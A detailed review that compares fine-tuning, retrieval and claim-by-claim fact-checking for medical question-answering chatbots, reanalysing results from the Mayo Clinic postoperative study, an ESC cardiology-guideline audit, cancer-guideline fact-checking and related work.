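Separate studies of retrieval and fine-tuning are hard to compare because they use different models, questions and graders. The Mayo Clinic team that compared graph and plain retrieval also tested plain retrieval against fine-tuning, in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026). They put the same 150 questions to four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash: the base model, a fine-tuned model, and each of these with the same plain retrieval. All three adapted versions scored far above the base model, but most of the improvement came from refusing questions unrelated to surgery.

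### The Mayo Clinic's four systems

Two experts wrote 600 question-answer pairs about recovery from surgery, based on public patient-education material. The team trained an adapter on 450 of these pairs for 20 epochs, which took 30–45 minutes, and used the other 150 as a validation set for choosing settings. For retrieval, they compiled a 360-page collection from sources such as the NHS and academic medical centres. The system added 20 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each to the prompt, for a total of up to about 41,000 tokens per question.

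The test set had 100 routine questions, 20 about emergencies and 30 unrelated to surgery. Only a refusal counted as correct for the unrelated questions. Three clinicians marked each answer correct or incorrect without knowing which system wrote it, and the majority verdict counted. One clinician and a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, each compared the answers with reference answers and scored hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe).

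| All 150 questions | Base model | Fine-tuned | Plain retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68.0% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| Hallucination, model judge | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Hallucination, clinician | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Average length in words | 562 | 105 | 113 | 145 |

Every adapted system hallucinated significantly less than the base model, but they did not differ significantly from one another. The judge rated fine-tuning slightly better than retrieval, while the clinician rated it slightly worse.

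### Where the extra correct answers came from

The overall accuracy combines two different tasks, and the results look much less dramatic when they are separate.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned | Plain retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, 120 routine and emergency questions | 102 (85.0%) | 109 (90.8%) | 110 (91.7%) | 116 (96.7%) |
| Correct refusals, 30 unrelated questions | 0 | 30 | 27 | 30 |

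The fine-tuned model gave 37 more correct responses than the base model, and 30 of them were refusals. The adapted systems had instructions to decline unrelated questions and wording for doing so, whereas the base model received only the question. If the base model had received the same instruction and followed it every time, its accuracy would have been 132 out of 150 (88%), and fine-tuning's lead would have shrunk from 25 percentage points to 5.

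The 50 emergency and unrelated questions also appeared word for word in the validation set. The fine-tuned model didn't train on them, but the team used that set to decide when to stop training and how to search. The perfect refusal scores are therefore weak evidence of how the systems would handle new unrelated questions.

On the 120 questions about surgery, only the combination of fine-tuning and retrieval was significantly better than the base model (adjusted p = 0.02). Readers can use the paper's odds ratios to calculate how many individual answers changed.

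| Compared with the base model | Wrong answers corrected, of 18 | Right answers spoiled, of 102 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Plain retrieval | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 17 | 3 | 14 |

Each method alone corrected almost everything the base model got wrong but introduced eight or nine new errors. By the same calculation, there were only three questions that both fine-tuning and retrieval got wrong. Their other errors were on different questions, so combining the methods could help.

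Some of these changes are probably noise in the grading. When the clinicians disagree about an answer, it can easily be marked right for one system and wrong for another, and they agreed only modestly on the fine-tuned model's answers (kappa 0.41, compared with 0.68 for retrieval). On the 93 questions where all three clinicians agreed about every system, fine-tuning scored 95.7%, retrieval 94.6% and the combination 97.8%, and the differences were not significant.

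The combination's advantage over retrieval alone is also uncertain. It answered six more surgical questions correctly and missed none that retrieval alone got right, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.25). The difference across all 150 questions was significant (p = 0.046) only because of three extra refusals. In the graph study by Prabha and colleagues, plain retrieval with the same model got 96% of the surgical questions right, matching the combination's score here. Using different questions and documents apparently changed plain retrieval's score about as much as adding fine-tuning did.

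### What the hallucination scores include

The hallucination averages also cover the 30 unrelated questions. If the reference answer to such a question is a refusal, a judge could mark any real answer as unsupported, even a true one. Suppose the base model scored 5 on all 30 and the fine-tuned model scored 1. Their averages on the other 120 questions would then be

base model: (150 × 2.3 − 30 × 5) ÷ 120 ≈ 1.6

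fine-tuned: (150 × 1.3 − 30 × 1) ÷ 120 ≈ 1.4

In the extreme case, the gap would fall from 1.0 to about 0.25. Readers can check this against the individual scores in the paper's supplement. The judge found no hallucination in at least half of the base model's answers, so a minority of bad scores must have raised the average, which is consistent with this case.

The base model was also at a disadvantage because its answers were longer. On routine questions they averaged 609 words, compared with 123 for the fine-tuned model and 137 for retrieval. Each answer received a single score, so the base model had more than four times as much text in which to include something unsupported. The clinicians may also have been able to tell from the length which answers came from the base model.

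The reference answers came from the same sources as the retrieval collection and the training pairs. Correct advice from elsewhere could therefore be mistaken for hallucination, and the base model was the only one that neither retrieved from those sources nor was fine-tuned on them. The reduction in hallucination is probably real, since the judge and the clinician both found it, but the scores likely overstate it.

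Fine-tuning didn't make the model hallucinate more, even after 20 epochs. This is consistent with the finding that learning unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination, because the training pairs repeated common patient advice that Gemini had probably seen already. The test questions also resembled the training questions about as closely as the training questions resembled one another. A clinic that trained a model on its own unusual protocols might get a worse result.

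None of the systems wrote at the sixth- to eighth-grade US reading level recommended for patients. On routine questions, the base model and the system combining fine-tuning and retrieval both averaged grade 10.5, the fine-tuned model 11.5 and the retrieval system 12.2.

### Five small models and the MedQuAD collection

In *Medical LLMs*, Pingua, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) compared the same two methods and their combination on five small open models. They used MedQuAD, a collection of 47,457 medical question-answer pairs from sources such as the US National Institutes of Health. They fine-tuned each model on these pairs for one epoch. For retrieval, they split the training data into passages and searched those. Each system then answered 75 questions.

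The study used 14 automatic scores to measure how closely the answers matched reference answers. One of them, BLEU, measures how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| BLEU score | Fine-tuned | Plain retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.048 | 0.123 | 0.104 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.036 | 0.111 | 0.136 |
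| Mistral-7B | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.089 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.042 |

Retrieval beat fine-tuning for every model on this measure. It was significantly better on all 14 scores for Llama, but on only four for Gemma and Qwen. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval clearly helped only Phi.

The test suited retrieval unusually well. If the 75 questions came from MedQuAD, which the paper doesn't make clear, the search could have returned the reference answer for the model to copy. The fine-tuned models had trained on the same text, so the comparison shows that models reproduce a document's wording more easily with the document in the prompt than after one epoch of training on it, but it doesn't show which answers contained more false statements.

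One of the 14 scores is meant to detect negation. On that score, fine-tuning did better than retrieval for Gemma (0.857 against 0.819) and Qwen (0.856 against 0.837), but neither difference was significant. Pingua and colleagues didn't test the base models without retrieval, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning improved anything.

### A 60% reduction in errors

Hassan, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, counted errors in free text. They fine-tuned two older open models, Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, on about 15,000 medical questions and answers, then tested them with and without five retrieved passages. The table shows accuracy on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, and on the MedMCQA exam.

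| | Base model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PubMedQA | 55.4% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Llama 2, MedMCQA | 47.2% | 56.8% | 64.3% |
| Falcon, PubMedQA | 52.1% | 61.2% | 68.9% |
| Falcon, MedMCQA | 44.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

At one point the paper compares 71.8% with "55.4% without retrieval", but 55.4% is the base model's score. The fine-tuned model scored 64.3% without retrieval, so a little over half of the improvement came from fine-tuning.

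Two medical professionals also checked a sample of 100 questions and answers and found factual errors in 35% of answers with fine-tuning alone and 14% with retrieval added. The paper's claim that retrieval reduced unsupported content by about 60% comes from these figures ((35 − 14) ÷ 35 = 0.6). In the terms used here, this is a fall in false answers.

The comparison probably exaggerates what retrieval adds. Hassan and colleagues included relevant passages in the training examples so that the models would learn to rely on them. They then measured fine-tuning alone by removing the passages, which tested the models under conditions they hadn't trained for. A model fine-tuned on questions and answers without passages might have had an error rate below 35%. They also didn't test a base model with retrieval, so fine-tuning may have contributed a great deal to the 14% result or almost nothing.

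Of the remaining errors, 32% were misread statistics, 28% were conclusions extended beyond the patients in a study, and 25% came from outdated documents. About 85% therefore involved a retrieved document that was old or that the model misused. The model still misread documents after training with passages in the prompt.

### Medically trained models with retrieval

A builder can also choose a model already trained on medicine. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions with and without eight passages from PubMed and Wikipedia. Without retrieval, the medical model Meditron-70B scored 55.0% and the general model Qwen2.5-72B scored 53.1%. With retrieval, Qwen scored higher, at 63.9% compared with 58.2% for Meditron.

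Averaging the three exams separately from the two sets of research questions shows where the change came from.

| | Qwen alone | Qwen with retrieval | Meditron alone | Meditron with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medical exams | 56.7% | 56.1% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| PubMedQA and BioASQ | 47.6% | 75.5% | 55.9% | 65.1% |

On the exams, Qwen already outscored Meditron without retrieval, and retrieval slightly lowered both models' scores. Retrieval raised Qwen's score by 28 points and Meditron's by 9 on the research questions, where the search could find the PubMed paper that contained the answer. Qwen had plenty of room to improve. Without retrieval it scored 30.9% on PubMedQA, below the one in three expected from guessing among "yes", "no" and "maybe".

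Li and Zhu suggest that Qwen was better at following instructions and using the passages. Medical training may have weakened those abilities in Meditron, but Meditron is based on Llama 2, an older model than Qwen2.5, and that could explain the whole difference. The study doesn't include Llama 2, and it doesn't count invented statements. In a separate test of longer answers, GPT-4 as judge rated answers with retrieval more useful, but GPT-4's own answers became less readable with retrieval.

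A better-controlled experiment favours medical training. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared MedGemma 4B with its base model, Gemma 3 4B, on 1,273 MedQA exam questions, using nearly identical prompts.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

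Medical training added 6.8 points, while retrieval made no significant difference to either model's score. Retrieval did change whether the answer was right on more than a fifth of the questions, but it did about as much harm as good. It corrected 156 of Gemma's wrong answers and made 145 of its right answers wrong. For MedGemma, the figures were 124 and 148.

The passages explained the answers to a different exam, so they may have had little to do with the cases in the questions. Buskila didn't measure their relevance. MedQA questions also depend heavily on reasoning from a patient's history. Wind and colleagues found something similar in radiology, where a single search left the average score of four medically trained models at 67%. Their multi-step search raised it to 75%, so these models could still benefit from better evidence.

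Buskila concludes that choosing a medical model is a more reliable investment than building retrieval. That is a fair reading for a small model answering exam questions. It is much weaker evidence for a clinic that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred replies, because Google's medical training of MedGemma was far more extensive. Exam results also don't show whether MedGemma would invent a dose when asked about a clinic's own protocol.

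### Findings that recur

Retrieval helped most when the search could return a document containing the answer, as in the studies of retrieval alone. This was true for the Mayo Clinic's patient-education material, MedQuAD and the questions written from PubMed papers. Standard retrieval usually added little on licensing exams. Hassan and colleagues' gain on MedMCQA is an exception, but their fine-tuned models had to answer without the passages they had trained with.

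The evidence for adding retrieval to a fine-tuned model is stronger than the evidence for adding fine-tuning to a model that already uses retrieval. Adding retrieval raised accuracy in the Mayo Clinic, MedQuAD and Llama 2 studies, although the Mayo Clinic gain wasn't significant. Adding fine-tuning produced six more correct surgical answers in the Mayo Clinic study, which wasn't significant either, and clearly improved one of the five MedQuAD models. A team that already has good retrieval would need its own evidence before paying experts to write hundreds of training pairs.

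No study here shows a difference in hallucination between fine-tuning and plain retrieval. Only the Mayo Clinic team measured hallucination with each method separately, and its 150 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### The experiment still to be done

No published study appears to have compared a base model, plain retrieval, graph retrieval, fine-tuning and their combinations on the same medical questions. The closest studies each lack at least one important part of this comparison.

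| Study | Base model | Plain retrieval | Graph retrieval | Fine-tuning or medical training | Invention measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabha and colleagues, fine-tuning study | Yes, without the same instructions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prabha and colleagues, graph study | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pingua and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hassan and colleagues | Yes | Only after fine-tuning | No | Yes | Only after fine-tuning |
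| Li and Zhu | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, from a different base | No |
| Buskila | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A systematic review by Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models*, covers the wider field up to May 2026. It includes 17 studies of retrieval, seven of fine-tuning and 11 of hybrids. It rates 25 of the 35 studies at high risk of bias and only one at low risk. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to pool their results.

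A fair experiment would test all eight combinations of the three methods: the base model with none of them, each method alone, each pair, and all three together. Every system would use the same base model. The training pairs, the passages and the graph would all come from the same documents, so that no method had better information than another.

All eight systems, including the base model, would get the same instructions on refusals and emergencies and the same target length, such as 150 words. The base model with good instructions matters most because it is the cheapest system a clinic could use.

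The test questions should include both facts the models already know and facts they don't, because either kind alone can misrepresent how much a graph helps. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four models on 24 textbook facts and 80 facts about fictional drugs and diseases. The models already got every textbook fact right, so the graph could not improve their scores. On the fictional facts, they scored 22–32% without the graph, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 100% with it. In another test, putting the source text in the prompt also produced 100%, so the graph was no more accurate than a passage when the question needed a single fact.

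Models can sometimes answer questions about recent facts without help. On 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, the models chose the right drug for a condition about 84% of the time unaided, often because a drug's name indicates its class. Researchers should therefore test what the base model knows instead of inferring it from the date of a fact.

Fine-tuning needs a further division between facts in the training pairs and facts left out of them. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a meta-analysis, shows why. The meta-analysis describes a fine-tuned system called MINT that ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training set, but in only 7.0% when it wasn't. A system with retrieval managed 13.8% on those unfamiliar diseases. The test set could therefore contain five groups of questions:

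| Questions | What they would reveal |
|---|---|
| Facts the base model reliably knows | How often each method spoils a right answer |
| Unknown facts in both the documents and the training pairs | Whether each method can supply a missing fact |
| Unknown facts in the documents but not the training pairs | What fine-tuning misses |
| Questions the documents can't answer | Whether the system abstains or invents |
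| Emergencies | Whether the system sends the patient for help |

Nobody should use the test questions to choose settings. Clinicians who haven't worked on the document collection should write the points each answer must include, and accept correct advice from sources outside the collection. Blinded graders should then count false claims, omissions and refusals separately. Vollmer and colleagues checked whether their blinding had worked, and others should too.

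The experiment would also have to be larger than the Mayo Clinic's. On the 120 surgical questions there, the combined system was right and the fine-tuned one wrong ten times, and the reverse happened three times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a study would need about 250 such questions, or about 380 with a correction for six comparisons. With 400 questions, eight systems would produce 3,200 answers. If three clinicians each graded every answer, they would make 9,600 judgements, which would take 320 hours in total at two minutes each. That is a lot of work but realistic, since the experts in the Yale study of retrieval made more than 80,000 judgements.

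## How to check a finished answer against retrieved guidelines

Most of the systems described so far give the model evidence before it writes. In verify-and-revise systems, the model answers first, then the system looks up evidence for each claim and rewrites the claims that the evidence contradicts. Each claim gets a verdict that a clinician can trace to a passage, but the model that gives the verdicts also makes many mistakes.

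### From an answer to a list of verdicts

Suppose a model answers the warfarin question from its weights. A second model splits the answer into claims. For each claim, the system searches the guideline collection and gives the closest passages, perhaps five, to a checker model, which returns one of three verdicts.

| Claim | What the passages contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen with warfarin makes bleeding more likely | The same warning | Supported |
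| You can take the full packet dose of paracetamol for as long as you need it | A limit on taking it for longer than a few days | Refuted |
| Ibuprofen is safe again ten days after the operation | Nothing about ten days | Unverifiable |

The writing model then receives the refuted claim with the checker's reason and fixes that claim, leaving the rest of the answer alone. The system splits and checks the new version in the same way. It stops when the checker refutes no claims or after a set number of rounds, often three.

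No passage contradicts the invented claim about ten days, so it stays in the answer. A builder could delete or label every unverifiable claim, but this would also affect true statements that the collection does not cover.

### An audit of 606 flagged claims

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested this method on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines dated 2021 to 2025. The researchers wrote 160 questions, 100 of them about patients from published case reports, and built a collection of 627 records that they checked by hand against the guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote each answer without any guideline text and under instructions not to hedge. The much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and checked them. Each question was run three times with each of four search set-ups, which produced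 1,920 final answers.

The researchers then audited all 606 claims that the checker had refuted in the first round, and a hospital doctor confirmed the true hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination: the claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Checker's error: the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
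| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Whether the last group should count as real errors is debatable. If the model stated superseded advice as current, a patient would want the system to correct it. Counting all 37 as real errors would raise the share of justified flags to 53%. Such mismatches are likely wherever guidelines change often. Zeng and colleagues identified 1,709 changed recommendations in 308 guideline updates, or between five and six per update on average.

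The search set-up made a modest difference. The last column below counts each hallucination once, however many times the checker flagged it.

| Search set-up | Flagged claims | True hallucinations | Share true | Distinct hallucinations caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 525 large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| 1,035 small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Small passages, correct guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
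| Small passages, correct guideline and section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Restricting the search to the correct section worked best, but the researchers knew which section was correct because they had written each question from it. A clinic's system would have to identify the section from the question.

Most of the 59 distinct hallucinations were close to what the guidelines contain. Of these 59, 25 gave a wrong number and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, while only six cited a guideline for something it doesn't contain. Masimov and colleagues conclude that the model misstates guideline content more than it invents claims. The method may partly explain this pattern. It can check a slightly wrong number against the correct one in the guideline, but it often labels a complete invention unverifiable, and the audit didn't cover unverifiable claims.

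### What an evaluator who trusted the checker would report

Many studies count every flagged claim as an error and every accepted claim as correct. The audit shows how inaccurate this method would have been.

| | Trusting the checker | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged in the first answers | 606 | 284 |
| The same, counting repeated claims once | 160 | 59 |
| Wrong claims among the 14,274 that the checker accepted | 0 | About 452 (95 to 963) |
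| Wrong claims still flagged in the final answers | 76 | 49 |

An evaluator who trusted the verdicts would have reported 606 hallucinations, 2.1 times the 284 that were correctly detected, or 2.7 times as many after removing repeats. They would also have missed every error among the accepted claims. The doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong, including a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims, or 452, were wrong. Adding these to the 284 gives a total of about 736 errors. The evaluator's count of 606 would therefore have been too low, even though more than half of the claims in it were not errors.

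The accepted errors also affect the paper's main result. Masimov and colleagues report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, and that hallucinated content fell roughly tenfold. The tenfold figure compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims, so comparing claims with claims gives a reduction closer to sixfold.

The 49 includes only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. The system doesn't try to rewrite claims it has accepted, so most of the 452 probably reached the final answers. If all of them did, the total number of errors fell from 736 to 501, or by about a third. Given the uncertainty in the 452, the reduction could be anywhere between 19% and 62%. One doctor's review of 100 claims is weak evidence for these estimates, but the 1.7% is clearly a minimum.

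### Missed errors and false alarms

In a single run, the checker caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known hallucinations, depending on the search set-up. Three runs together caught 71% to 80%, and Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times where missing an error matters. However, each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, and the checker can't catch an error that the answer doesn't contain, so some of the variation between runs may come from the writing. A clinic would need to check the same answer three times, which has a less certain benefit. The catch rates look better than they are because the 59 include only hallucinations that the checker flagged at least once.

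False alarms have several causes. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) divides a checker's reasoning into six steps and gives typical errors, such as misunderstanding the claim or the passage, failing to combine several passages, or misjudging how strong the evidence is. He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MedFact*, tested 20 models on 2,116 Chinese medical texts and found that they tended to mark correct information as wrong, which the paper calls "over-criticism". Having several models confer, or giving a model more time to reason, made this tendency worse. On a different dataset with the same name, *MedFact* (2025), people judged medical claims with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for GPT-4o and 71.0% for GPT-4o mini, though newer models should do better.

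A stronger checker might therefore have helped in the cardiology study, but probably not enough. When GPT-5.4 judged the same flagged claims, it refuted 234 of the 284 real hallucinations and 113 of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had refuted by mistake. If the system had acted only when both models refuted a claim, the share of correct flags would have risen from 47% to 61%, but it would have missed 50 real hallucinations. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so the same gaps in knowledge may have affected its checks.

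Disagreement between the two models still helps decide which claims a person should read. The doctor's sample contained 100 accepted claims. Of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed, three were wrong, compared with two of the other 89.

### Corrections that spoil correct claims

A false alarm does more harm in a system that rewrites the answer than in one that only adds a warning. Suppose the answer gives the correct limit on paracetamol for someone on warfarin, but the search returns a general leaflet that gives the ordinary dose. The checker marks the correct limit as wrong, and the writing model replaces it with a dose that could be unsafe for this patient.

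In the cardiology study, the system fully corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations. The checker also mistakenly refuted 75 distinct claims, and rewriting made 15 of them wrong, so the system introduced about two errors for every five it fixed. Of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers, 17 (35%) came from the correction step.

Rewriting can also remove useful content. The writing model weakened 11 of 18 distinct claims that were correct according to another source, until the checker stopped flagging them. This is safe, but it gives the patient a vaguer answer. Depending on the search set-up, rewriting ended with no refuted claims in 85% to 95% of cases, but this measures only whether the answers passed the checker.

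### Checking an answer that already used retrieval

Masimov and colleagues did not test a version that retrieved passages before writing, so their study can't show whether it is better to retrieve before or after. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) tests what checking adds to plain retrieval, which is closer to the choice that most builders face. Its system first answers using seven passages retrieved from cancer guidelines. It then retrieves seven more for each claim and rewrites the claims it classifies as false. Retrieving new passages for each claim worked better than reusing the original ones.

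GPT-4o did all the writing and checking, and people with medical training graded the results. The tumour board questions came from real cases in which a group of cancer specialists had discussed the patient's treatment.

| | Prostate cancer | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| False claims found | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
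| Flags that were right | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The first column is the least reliable guide to performance on new questions because the researchers chose their settings using that set. On the other three sets, the system found about half of the false claims and improved more answers than it damaged. The perfect score for flags in the second column is based on changes to only seven answers.

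The large gain on tumour board cases makes sense, because no guideline passage answers such a case directly and the first answer is more likely to contain mistakes. But only one supervised researcher graded these cases, while four blinded physicians graded the prostate and breast cancer set.

The abstract reports answer improvements of up to 50% and a hallucination detection rate of 80%, but these come from different models and different questions. MedGemma 27B detected 80% of hallucinations on the prostate cancer questions. On the tumour board cases, where half the answers improved, GPT-4o detected only 25%. Hallucinations made up at most 2% of claims in every GPT-4o test, so these detection rates are based on very few hallucinations.

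A far larger share of flags were correct in Vladika and colleagues' study than in the cardiology study, which used a smaller model as the checker. Vladika and colleagues also gave their checker four worked examples in the prompt, which raised the share of false claims it found from 44% to 78% but lowered the share of its flags that were correct from 95% to 61%. A builder can therefore choose, at least to some extent, whether the checker misses more errors or raises more false alarms.

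The choice of model mattered even more. On the prostate cancer questions, MedGemma improved 30% of its answers and made 6% worse, while Qwen 3 32B improved 18% and made 16% worse. OpenBioLLM 70B, also a medical model, improved only 4% and made 10% worse, so the procedure can do more harm than good with some models.

Vladika and colleagues also tried self-refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without checking each claim against new passages. They scored fact-checking and self-refine on a set of cases with 1,337 criteria for following guidelines. GPT-4o's score rose from 25.4 to 26.5 with fact-checking and to 28.3 with self-refine. The small Llama 3.2 3B rose from 20.2 to 24.6 with fact-checking but only to 21.0 with self-refine. The score measures completeness more than accuracy, so GPT-4o's result doesn't show that self-refine removed more false statements than fact-checking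 did.

### Checking summaries against a patient's record

Two related studies check summaries of hospital records rather than answers to medical questions. If a summary mentions an operation that appears nowhere in the patient's record, the operation is probably invented. But if an answer makes a claim that the retrieved guidelines don't mention, that is much weaker evidence that the claim is invented, because no guideline covers everything that is true.

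*CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a knowledge graph from each patient's record, including diagnoses, medicines and test results. For every sentence in a discharge summary, the system retrieves related facts from the graph, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B model grades how well they support the sentence, from strong support to contradiction. The system explains the errors it finds but doesn't rewrite them.

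A language model inserted the errors in the test summaries, for example by changing aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the fine-tuned model found 90.9% of the contradictions, compared with 43.0% before training, and its contradiction flags were correct 76.5% of the time. Fine-tuning for the exact task helped considerably, as it did for the detectors trained on *MedHal*.

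The graph's contribution is less clear. Ye and colleagues compare their system's F1 of 0.831 with 0.639 for a checker that searched the record as plain text, but that checker also used a different model, Qwen3-Plus, without fine-tuning. When Qwen3-Plus used the graph, it scored 0.658 on contradicted and unsupported sentences together, 0.019 more than with plain text. Most of the system's advantage therefore came from the checking model.

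Planted errors may also be a poor guide to real ones. When Ye and colleagues ran the system on summaries written by the medical model Meditron-7B, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them for invented facts. No clinician checked these flags, and invented facts were the system's weakest category in the main test, with an F1 of 0.111. That score seems to require naming the right type of error, so the system may have detected some invented facts but labelled them as another type.

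*Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) checks a summary against the record using fixed rules instead of a language model. The program turns both into short facts, each with an item, an attribute, a value and a time. It matches each fact in the summary to the closest one in the record, then looks for conflicting numbers, reversed negatives, impossible sequences of events and similar faults.

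The paper reports 89% precision on 3,786 facts, but that figure covers only the facts the program judged "supported". From the published counts, the program flagged 1,158 facts as unsupported, and 656 of those flags (57%) were right. It also passed 288 of the 944 facts that lacked support. A system that rewrote every flagged fact would have risked introducing errors into the 502 that were flagged wrongly.

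Rules give the same verdict every time and suit numbers well. Masimov and colleagues suggest adding a program that compares the numbers and the wording of recommendations in a claim with those in its passage. They estimate it would have caught four of the five errors the doctor found among accepted claims.

### When to check afterwards, and what it costs

Retrieving before drafting is better when the model is unlikely to know the answer, as with a hospital's own protocol. Without the protocol, the first draft will contain guesses or leave points out, and a checker can't examine a claim the draft omits. Rewriting adds missing details only sometimes. In the study by Vladika and colleagues, a model judge's completeness score for MedGemma rose from 81 to 86 after checking, while GPT-4o's fell from 93 to 92.

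Checking afterwards suits questions that the model already answers well, where passages in the prompt could make correct answers worse. It also works on text from outside the hospital, such as the output of a commercial chatbot that the hospital can't modify. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between selecting evidence before writing each sentence and writing first. Selecting evidence first means later checks take less work, but the answer can omit a true fact if the search misses a relevant passage. Writing first lets the model combine what it learned in training, but the system then has to trace every claim back to a source.

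Builders can combine the two, as Vladika and colleagues did. *VerifAI* (2026) describes a biomedical search engine that retrieves papers, writes an answer with citations and then tests whether the sources support each claim. *Self-MedRAG* (Ryan, Gumilang and colleagues, 2026) uses the check to decide whether to search again. If the passages support less than 70% of the model's reasons for its answer, the system adds the unsupported reasons to the query and tries again. Accuracy rose from 69.1% to 79.8% on research questions and from 80.0% to 83.3% on a medical exam. Ryan and colleagues measured only whether the final choice was correct, so these results don't test their claim that the method reduces unsupported statements.

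Checking and correcting an answer costs little money but takes much more computing than generating the answer once. Masimov and colleagues paid about 1.7 cents to check and correct each answer, so three runs would cost about five cents. Vladika and colleagues used around ten times as many tokens as the first answer needed. The patient also waits longer, because the chatbot can't safely show a draft it may still correct.

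Clinicians' time is likely to be the larger expense. Before letting a system rewrite answers, a team could have a clinician review 100 flagged claims and 100 accepted ones without seeing the system's verdicts. If about half of the flags are wrong, as in the cardiology study, the team could show the flags to staff as warnings and leave the text unchanged.

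## How to weigh fluency, coverage and invented content when choosing a design

In the cardiology study, rewriting sometimes got a correct claim past the checker only by making it vaguer. Any system can reduce its false statements this way, by saying less. A builder who looks only at hallucination rates may therefore choose a system whose rate is low because it gives patients little information.

### Signs that a system is saying less

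More refusals are the easiest sign of lost coverage to notice, and shorter answers are another. In the Mayo Clinic's fine-tuning study, retrieval cut the average routine answer from 609 words to 137. Graders have to count the must-have points in the answers to find out whether the missing words mattered. If completeness holds steady while length falls, the system has probably removed padding.

A grader looking for false statements might pass a vague answer that tells the patient almost nothing. When one chatbot was asked whether garlic can treat cancer, it replied that this was unclear but that garlic "is said to have potential cancer-preventive effects".

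Answers that stay close to their sources can also be harder to read, because guidelines are written for professionals. This matters in a system for patients, who get little use from an accurate answer they can't follow. The Mayo Clinic's retrieval answers averaged a US reading level of grade 12.2, compared with 10.5 for the base model.

### Three sources for a cancer chatbot

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, measured both refusals and hallucinations in six chatbots. Each chatbot used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 with the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, the top ten Google results, or no added information. Each answered 62 questions in Japanese. The cancer website covered 31 of them, and the other 31 came from concerns that people had posted on Yahoo! Answers, such as which mushroom works best against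 cancer.

| Chatbot | Answered, of 62 | Answers with a hallucination | As a share of answers | Answers without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, cancer website | 22 | 0 | 0% | 22 |
| GPT-3.5, cancer website | 30 | 2 | 7% | 28 |
| GPT-4, web search | 30 | 8 | 27% | 22 |
| GPT-3.5, web search | 50 | 14 | 28% | 36 |
| GPT-4 alone | 62 | 23 | 37% | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 62 | 25 | 40% | 37 |

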